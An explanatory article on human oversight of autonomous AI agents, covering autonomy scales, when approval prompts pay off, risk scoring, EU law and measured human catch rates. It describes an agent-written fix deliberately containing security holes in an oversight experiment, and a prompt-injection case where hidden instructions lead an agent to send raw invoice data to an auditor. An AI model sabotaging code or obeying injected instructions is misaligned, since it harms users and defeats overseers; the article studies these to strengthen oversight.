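# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: setting the degree of autonomy and measuring the collaboration

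## What it means to oversee an AI agent

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising software that acts on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent changes things outside the conversation by running programs, editing files, sending messages or spending money. It usually does this over many steps, with a large language model choosing each one. People who use agents must therefore decide which steps a human will review, which ones the agent may take alone, and who can stop it. Engineers faced an early version of this problem in the 1970s with remotely operated undersea vehicles, and later in cockpits and power stations. With AI agents, the sequences of actions are longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and recommends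 human decisions at chosen points instead.

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop becomes very slow, and the engineer on duty asks a coding agent, which can read and change software, to find and fix the fault. The agent searches the logs and finds that a recent change makes the program hold on to memory it no longer needs. It then writes a correction, tests it, restarts the service and releases the new version to customers. The whole job might take sixty commands. Companies already sell agents for such work. Microsoft offers one that investigates faults in services on its Azure cloud and can then restart the services or give them more capacity.

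### Where a person can act

The engineer's first chance to oversee the agent comes before it runs any commands, when she sets its goal and limits. She tells it to bring response times back to normal, leave the customer database alone, and change nothing in the payment code. The less she intends to watch the agent, the more it matters if she leaves something out. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more often from errors of design or specification than from mistakes in execution.

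She can also ask for a plan, then approve, reject or rewrite it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built this into its coding agent, Claude Code. In "plan mode" the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, but it ordinarily cannot edit the code until the user approves its plan. The user can first change the plan in a text editor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action.

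A request of that second kind is a permission prompt, in which a person approves or refuses one action before it runs. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure agent gives a typical example. The agent reports that an application is running slowly because of high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows "Approve" and "Deny" buttons.

An engineer who does not want to approve or reject each action can let the agent run and watch it. Practitioners say a human is "in the loop" when the agent has to wait for her and "on the loop" when it does not. Watching is of little use unless she can also interrupt, whether by pausing the agent, sending it a correction, taking over its work or shutting it off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a takeover button does not prove that anyone is in control. According to *Keeping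 an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a person can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise that something is wrong and has enough control to change it. A tired engineer facing four hundred lines of log output may well be able to stop the agent but not understand the output well enough to see that she should.

Finally, she can check the result by reading the changed lines, running the tests and seeing whether memory use stays flat through Saturday. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files without asking and the user reviews the changes afterwards. Checking afterwards suits work that somebody can undo. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's saved changes to a code repository as reversible, and an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. The restart falls between the two, because the service comes back but the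 orders that customers abandoned during that minute may not.

### Agent, action, autonomy, oversight

Agents have no agreed definition, as Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 study of how people use them. A workable definition is an AI system that uses tools to take actions in pursuit of a goal. An action is one step that the agent takes through a tool, such as running a command, editing a file, making a payment or restarting the checkout service. The agent's written explanation of why memory ran out is not an action.

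The language model is only one part of such a system. Zhu and Cai write the whole as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, memory, tools and passwords, and also its approval steps. Oversight lives largely in H. Two companies can therefore run an identical model and have agents that differ a good deal in what they do unsupervised.

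Autonomy is how far an agent may proceed without a human decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes it from agency, the range of things an agent can reach. In the paper's example, an agent that runs unwatched in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but little agency. An agent with dozens of tools has more agency, but it is less autonomous than the first if it keeps stopping for its user's advice.

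Oversight is a person's ability to understand, correct and stop what an agent does, before, during or after the action. Gaube and colleagues add that it must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to the job and trains them for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An engineer who answers every prompt without reducing harm fails that test. They also distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight, such as an engineer refusing a restart; systemic oversight, in which developers study many cases and redesign the system; and compliance oversight, in which somebody enforces regulations and contracts. The EU's AI Act is one such regulation, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

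### Why autonomy is separate from capability

Claude Code shows that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, because the user can change its autonomy mid-session by pressing two keys. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the mode for accepting edits, it changes files in its working folder freely but still asks about most other commands. In auto mode, which Anthropic now makes the starting mode for interactive sessions, a separate model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Another mode bypasses nearly all checks. The same model, with the same skills, can run in every mode, so switching modes changes only its permission to act.

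Microsoft also separates an agent's "run mode", which determines whether it asks before acting, from its permissions, which determine whether it can reach a given resource. The agent can act only if both allow it. An engineer who worries about the customer database can thus require approval for every change to it or withhold access. But an agent that lacks a permission prompts for temporary access to act on the user's behalf, even in autonomous mode, and an engineer who approves everything would grant that request too. Approval also doesn't make an action more reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on the tool and on the cost of restoring the data.

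Some researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. In a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), levels of autonomy rise with the generality of the AI, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to full agent, and more capable systems unlock the higher levels. This is partly right, since a model that cannot read a log should not be left to run the checkout service. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy. They grade capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5, and a C4 system may go no higher than A4. The organisation chooses a level within that limit according to risk, reversibility and its own readiness. They compare this to employment, where a person fully able to do a task alone may still need a manager's approval first. They applied the scheme to a working data engineering agent at their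 company and deliberately kept the agent below the level its abilities would have allowed.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang insist most firmly that autonomy is a design decision, yet their proposed measure of it also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and assigns the level based on how much help it needed. This procedure measures the least supervision with which the agent can succeed, rather than how much supervision its designers built in. A very able agent that normally prompts the user before every command would score as fully autonomous if the evaluator switched the prompts off for the first round.

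### The scales of autonomy

The oldest scale in common use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms. Later authors have slightly reworded its ten levels. The familiar version is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
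| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer judges it necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

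The scale ranks ways of dividing a single decision between a person and a computer. Up to level 5, nothing happens without the person's consent. From level 7 upward, the computer acts first, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told about it. Microsoft's Review mode, where the agent proposes the restart and waits, is level 5, and its Autonomous mode, where the agent restarts the service and reports having done so, is level 7.

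A single number, however, doesn't describe the work that leads up to a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided that work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. On the Friday evening, the agent may collect and analyse the logs on its own, recommend a restart, and then wait for the engineer to approve it. Automation is then high in the first two stages and much lower in the last two. The engineer decides on the restart using evidence that the agent gathered and interpreted, which is a weakness the ten-level scale would not show.

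Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role over a whole task. An *operator* directs the work herself and asks the agent for specific help, such as a log summary or a line of code. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and carries out the task. She can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or needs her consent for a consequential action. An *observer* has the activity log and an emergency off-switch.

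The last three roles are easiest to tell apart by what the agent asks. In the running example, an agent writes a research report. It asks a consultant what the report should achieve, asks an approver to accept or reject a format it has picked, and delivers the report to an observer. The level of autonomy also depends on how often the agent needs approval. An agent that needs consent before every step sits near the bottom of the scale, while one that needs it twice in a night sits near the top, although both show their user the same kind of prompt. Several later frameworks have adopted the five roles, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses them to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

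An agent usually needs different levels of autonomy for different actions. The engineer might let hers read logs without asking, restart the test copy of the shop and tell her afterwards, and restart the real shop only with her consent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this the rule for software security work, and assigns a maximum level to each class of action in each phase of a program's life. Microsoft sets the mode for each type of incident or scheduled task, with a general setting only as a fallback, and recommends review for faults in live systems and autonomy for faults in test systems. One mode can still cover several levels. In Microsoft's review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on the cloud infrastructure. Unless an administrator adds further controls, the same agent can send an email without asking, so an engineer who sees "review" on the settings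 page can't assume that the agent needs her consent to send information outside the company.

### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Whoever stands at a checkpoint, human or automated, can err in two directions, and three rates describe the result. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. Take an invented reviewer who sees 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful:

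| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. The catch rate is 9/10, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 99/990, or 10%. This sounds like a decent reviewer, and yet only 9 of the 108 stops, about one in twelve, were justified. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the justified share of stops is

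*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If harmful actions become a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, and the reviewer is just as good, only about one stop in 1,100 is justified. A person asked to handle those stops would soon learn to approve them automatically. Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure, because a reviewer who allows everything judges 99% of the actions in the table correctly, compared with 90% for the one who caught nine of the ten dangers.

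Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of how well they review. Nobody has sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless ones, so the figure is neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. To measure a catch rate, somebody must know the right answers beforehand, for instance by planting dangerous commands. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. It showed each of them one clearly dangerous command, and 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

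Like anyone who puts an agent to work, the engineer with the broken checkout page faces two questions. The first is how much supervision each action needs, given what it could damage, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how much human attention is available. The second is how she would know that the arrangement works, since a month without visible problems could mean either that her agent is safe or that nothing has yet gone badly enough for anyone to notice.

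## Deciding which actions need a human

A permission prompt is worth showing when it is likely to prevent more harm than the interruption causes. Suppose the checkout agent is about to run a command that has probability *p* of being harmful and would cause a loss *L* if it is. If the agent runs it without asking, the expected loss is *pL*.

If the agent asks, the engineer spends time and attention worth *c*. She stops a harmful command with probability *r*, her catch rate, so an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L* remains. She also stops a harmless command with probability *f*, her false-alarm rate, and each such mistake costs *D* in delay and rework. The expected cost of asking is therefore

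*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fD*.

Asking is the cheaper choice when this comes to less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fD*.

On the left is the harm she can expect to prevent, and on the right is the price of asking her.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, each question costs one dollar, there are no false alarms, and the catch rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test. If the loss would be $10,000, asking prevents 0.01 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $13.60 of expected harm for one dollar. If the loss would be $50, asking prevents about 7 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 50 cents, so more training or concentration would not make that prompt worthwhile.

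The smallest loss worth asking about is *c*/(*pr*), which grows as the reviewer gets worse:

| Catch rate | Smallest loss worth a one-dollar question, at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | $100 |
| 90% | $111 |
| 50% | $200 |
| 13.6% | $735 |

For a command that could cost $400, an approval prompt saves money only if the reviewer is careful. False alarms raise the smallest loss that justifies a prompt. If the weakest reviewer in the table also blocks 10% of harmless commands, at a cost of $20 each, that threshold rises from $735 to about $2,190.

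### Allow, ask or forbid

The engineer can also forbid the command, an option the inequality above leaves out. In the earlier example with a $10,000 loss, allowing the command has an expected cost of $100. Asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands costs $87.40, because she misses most of them. If doing without a harmless command costs $20, forbidding the command has an expected cost of $19.80. Forbidding it is therefore the best choice, even though asking the reviewer is better than allowing it.

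Asking would be the cheapest of the three options for any chance of harm between 0.01% and 95% if the reviewer were perfect, but with the weak reviewer it is cheapest only between about 0.07% and 0.22%. Below that range the engineer should let the agent proceed, and above it she should withhold the permission. An organisation that knows its reviewers are inattentive should therefore use fewer prompts and more prohibitions.

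Thresholds of this kind are older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived them for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on this probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Unlike with *p* above, a high value favours acting.

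Horvitz gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chose the option with the highest expected utility. If *p*(*G*) is the probability that the user has the goal *G*, the expected utility of acting is

*p*(*G*) · *u*(act, *G*) + (1 − *p*(*G*)) · *u*(act, not *G*),

with matching expressions for asking and for doing nothing. The following utilities are invented, but they keep the order he considered typical:

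| | User wants a meeting | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is best when the probability is below 22%, the point where 0.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) equals 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). Asking is best between 22% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%. These thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted window annoys a user more when she is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold for acting falls. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, which Horvitz regarded as an implicit judgment about the utilities.

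LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answer settled the question. But an engineer reviewing a coding agent's unfamiliar database command may not know whether it is harmful, so her approval may be weak evidence that the command is safe. The rule for agents therefore needs a catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Horvitz also advised designers to limit the harm from wrong guesses, and to let a program do less when its guess is uncertain. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. The checkout agent can similarly try its correction on the test copy of the shop first. This lowers *L*, and if *L* is low enough, no prompt is needed.

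For a fault that does its damage over time, the loss is roughly

*L* = (damage per hour × hours until somebody repairs it) + cost of the repair + whatever nobody can repair.

Suppose a faulty release loses the shop $600 an hour and is easy to reverse. If an alarm sounds and the old version is back within five minutes, the loss is $50. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected loss is 50 cents, so a question that costs a dollar is not worth asking. If nobody notices the fault from nine on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, the loss is $36,000, and asking even the weak reviewer prevents about $49 of expected harm. The two cases differ only in how long the fault lasts. A good alarm can therefore reduce harm more than a prompt to a reviewer, because it also limits losses from faults the reviewer would have approved.

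Early detection only helps with damage that somebody can still undo. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, discovering it after five minutes instead of three days doesn't bring the list back. Backups can fail, and an agent with access to them may delete them along with the original. Before engineers remove an approval prompt because an action is reversible, they should test that they can reverse it.

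### Scoring risk in practice

Many organisations use a risk matrix to decide which actions need a human. The matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, link such ratings to forms of supervision. In their scheme, people monitor a low-risk system, such as software that processes non-serious side effects in a clinical trial, and intervene when something looks wrong. For medium- and high-risk tasks, such as choosing the trial's participants, a person takes part in the decision.

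Risk matrices lose a lot of information. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. A hypothetical matrix could score probabilities below 1% as 1, those from 1% to 10% as 2, and higher ones as 3. It could score losses below $1,000 as 1, those from $1,000 to $10,000 as 2, and larger ones as 3. The priority would be the product of the two scores.

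| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a settings file | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Release a new version | 9% | $9,000 | $810 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Delete old customer records | 0.9% | $1,000,000 | $9,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The first two actions have the same score, but one is 81 times as risky as the other. The deletion is by far the most dangerous action, yet it has the lowest score. Multiplying the scores causes part of the problem, because they only rank the bands. A severity score of 3 here can mean a loss a hundred times larger than a score of 2, but multiplying counts it as only 1.5 times as large.

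The errors are worst when likelihood falls as severity rises. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", and the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking the hazards at random would be better. For example, suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is in the lower half of both scales, so the matrix rates it low. One with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is in the upper half of one scale, so the matrix rates it medium. But likelihood times severity is 0.14 for the first hazard and only 0.035 for the second, and every hazard rated medium has a smaller product than every hazard rated low. Coding agents may well fit this pattern, with many small mistakes and a very occasional disaster.

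People still use risk matrices because they are simple, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that they are recommended especially where data are scarce. The petroleum industry has long experience with them, and an article from that industry, JPT's *Risk management*, reviews 30 papers that presented matrices as best practice. It discusses known defects, including inconsistent decisions about which risks to accept and a tendency for raters to choose the middle categories. A matrix can start a useful conversation about what might go wrong, but it is a poor way to decide which of an agent's commands may run without human review.

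Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a more elaborate score for AI agents at financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6(*I* × *A*) + 0.4*T*.

Impact *I* runs from 1 to 10, and autonomy *A* runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. *T* measures the tools the agent has. A read-only tool adds 0.5 or 1 point, depending on whether its data are internal or external. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. *T* is capped at 20. Agents that score at least 28.5 out of a possible 38 are in the top tier and undergo the strictest tests, while those below 15.2 are in the bottom tier. An agent that executes trades, with *I* = 10, *A* = 5 and *T* = 13, scores 35.2.

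The formula adds the tool term with a ceiling, instead of multiplying everything, so that a long list of harmless tools doesn't inflate the score. One example agent indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Simply adding its tool points to *I* × *A* would give 32, close to the trading agent's score, while the formula gives 9.2.

The treatment of human approval is less convincing. Moving from no review to approval of every action cuts *I* × *A* by 80%, but a reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% removes only 13.6% of the danger. With approval required for every action, even an agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score gets 13.4, which puts it in the bottom tier. The impact scale also depends partly on whether a human confirms the result, so the formula counts the same safeguard twice. It also gives the whole agent one score, whether the agent is reading a price or wiring money.

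### Which numbers are measured

Neither the matrices nor the agent score avoid guesswork. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the head of the business line assign the impact score and a senior risk officer countersign it. They chose the ceiling on tool points for a simulation of 17 invented agents, and say that a real organisation would have to calibrate it. The expected-cost rule also needs estimates, but each refers to something that an organisation could in principle observe:

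| Input | What an organisation can measure | What it usually guesses |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of harm | Past failures on similar actions | The chance for a new or rare action |
| *L*, loss | Sales lost per hour, time to restore a backup | Lost trust, legal claims, leaked data |
| *r*, catch rate | Share of planted dangerous actions that reviewers stop | Their performance on subtler dangers |
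| *c*, cost of asking | Seconds per prompt, multiplied by wages | The cost of a broken train of thought |
| *f*, false-alarm rate | Share of harmless test actions that reviewers block | The rate under real deadlines |
| *D*, cost of a wrong block | Time until the work resumes | The value of work nobody tried again |

The chance of harm is usually the least certain of these numbers. A track record can put an upper limit on it for familiar actions, and an agent can estimate its own chance of error, though such estimates need checking. The engineer often doesn't need an exact figure. With a $10,000 loss, a one-dollar question and the weak reviewer, asking is better than allowing the command once *p* exceeds one in 1,360, so she only has to judge whether the chance of harm is above or below that. If she can't tell, asking is the safer choice, because a prompt costs her only a dollar while a mistake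 may cost thousands.

### How small risks add up

An action can be too safe to ask about while the job it belongs to is not safe at all. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 200 actions is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

To keep the risk for the whole job at 1%, the engineer would need an agent that causes harm about once in 20,000 actions. The 18% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. An agent that misunderstands its goal at the start may make the same error forty times. The chance of at least one harm is then lower than 18%, but a job that goes wrong may contain many harms. However the mistakes are related, the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed 200 × 0.1%, or 20%.

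Small, reversible risks are better handled by one check of the whole job than by a prompt before each of its two hundred actions. Suppose each harm would cost $500 and each prompt costs $1. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 50 cents of expected loss per prompt, so no single prompt is worthwhile. But the expected loss over the whole job is $100. If the engineer spends $10 worth of time checking the finished work and finds half the faults while she can still undo them, she prevents $50 of expected loss.

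Adding up the risks of single actions also misses harm that arises only from their combination. Suppose the checkout agent reads customer records to reproduce the fault, copies the failing request into a log, and attaches the log to a public bug report. The engineer might reasonably allow each action alone, but together they publish a customer's address. The chance of harm depends on everything the agent has already done, which a fixed list of approved commands doesn't take into account. She could instead make permission depend on that history, so that once the agent has read customer data, anything it sends outside the company needs her approval.

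Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the same problem in systems of several agents, where every agent passes its own test but the combination does something nobody intended. They record which other agents' output each agent uses. When an agent fails a test, their software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six dependent agents and left the other ten running. This limits the spread of a failure that a test has found, but the software blocks nothing if every agent passes and only the combination is harmful.

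### Adjusting caution as results come in

The engineer could also start with a rough level of caution and correct it with experience. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight.

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility *U*. One option is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody else.
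2. Several overseers score every option. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that produces a number.
3. For each option, the software takes the difference between each overseer's score for that option and the same overseer's score for the baseline. The sum of these differences, ignoring their signs, is the penalty Δ.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value of *U* − λΔ, where λ is the current level of caution.
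5. After the action, somebody or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the software changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the rate of harm that the organisation is prepared to accept and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the agent rates a quick repair at 0.9 and doing nothing at 0.3, and the repair has a penalty of 1.5. The agent makes the repair as long as λ is below 0.4. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which is how the method holds harm to one action in twenty.

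Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *n* actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 2 and η = 0.3, the second term is about 2.6 percentage points after 300 actions, and it shrinks towards zero as the agent continues. The result requires no assumption about which situations arise, and it holds even if an adversary picks them.

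It does assume that the baseline causes no loss, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline, and that the software learns the true loss after each action. The proof tolerates random errors in the reported loss and bounded delays, but not harms that nobody notices. If people discover only half of the harms, the method will keep the rate of discovered harms to 5%, but the true rate can approach 10%.

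Choosing the baseline is no easier, because doing nothing may be the worst option when a database is only half moved. An organisation could make "ask the engineer" the baseline, and the method would then determine when to interrupt her. But the guarantee would hold only if she caught every harmful action, and no measurement of human reviewers supports that assumption.

For their main experiment, Overman and Bayati used 300 real software bugs from a public benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each bug. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security hole. The most minimal never did, and it served as the baseline. Ten overseers built on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it with four randomly chosen files.

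| Method | Corrections with a security hole | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal correction | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated oversight, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated oversight, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough correction | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met the 5% target exactly, but the overseers' judgment seems to have contributed little. The other figures in the table imply that ignoring the overseers and choosing the thorough correction at random for one fault in eleven would have given 5.0% with a security hole and about 13.5% solved. The overseers improved on that by two or three faults out of 300. The method does, however, find the right amount of caution without anybody knowing how often the agent cheats. When the experimenters raised the rate of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the method stayed within about two percentage points of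 the target, while an adjustable majority vote overshot it badly.

Overman and Bayati consider their method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average and becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong. A company can accept a known rate of clumsy code changes, but it can't wait until its agent has deleted the customer database to restrict that action. Actions like that still need a limit set in advance, based on how much damage a single mistake would do.

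### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*), the same two quantities used in the expected-cost rule.

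The system's provider must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The article does not set a minimum catch rate or require a person to approve each output, except for certain biometric identifications, which two people must usually confirm separately.

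Many agents fall outside these duties. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no "agent" category, and that a system's duties depend on what it does and whom it affects. They classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but list transparency duties instead for ordinary coding agents. On that reading, the engineer's checkout agent would probably not have to comply with Article 14. They also found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

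The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it that summer. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The legislators cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

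One of those late standards, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body, DIN, published the European draft in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft covers all sectors and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its public table of contents includes the time available to react, cases in which nobody could intervene in real time, and overloaded overseers. It divides oversight measures into later review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, which allows for arrangements where nobody approves individual actions. Another section covers testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

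How strictly human oversight will be tested is still undecided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the agent has a stop button and that someone is assigned to press it, but needs an experiment to find out whether that person would press it in time.

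## How well people review an agent's actions

Suppose the agent repairing the checkout page wants to install a software package before it tests its correction. The engineer sees only the command "python3 setup.py" and must approve or refuse it. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown too little for the user to judge the effect (a few involved both).

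Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in current products are a single line showing only the raw command. Users get more information when an agent presents a plan or shows the changed lines in a file edit.

People don't always read an agent's permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Most look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

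Someone who reads an agent's request carefully can still miss a violation if the request leaves out the relevant fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals that sending the file would break the user's rule.

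Each decision about an agent's action takes between a few seconds and most of a minute. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds per action. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 16 seconds per decision with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done. At $90 an hour for the engineer's time, a decision costs between 20 cents and a dollar, not counting the interruption to her own work.

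Refusing an action can also cause problems. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the actions their task required, and each such refusal leaves work undone or makes the agent look for another route. The agent also has to guess why the user refused. The engineer may object to this particular install command or to installing anything at all, and an agent that assumes the first may fetch the same package another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean.

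### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6% catch rate comes from the largest test of human review. The 1,053 testers were professionals whom Anthropic had hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences, because only the text had changed.

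The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

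If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where human review could have helped most.

Their catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

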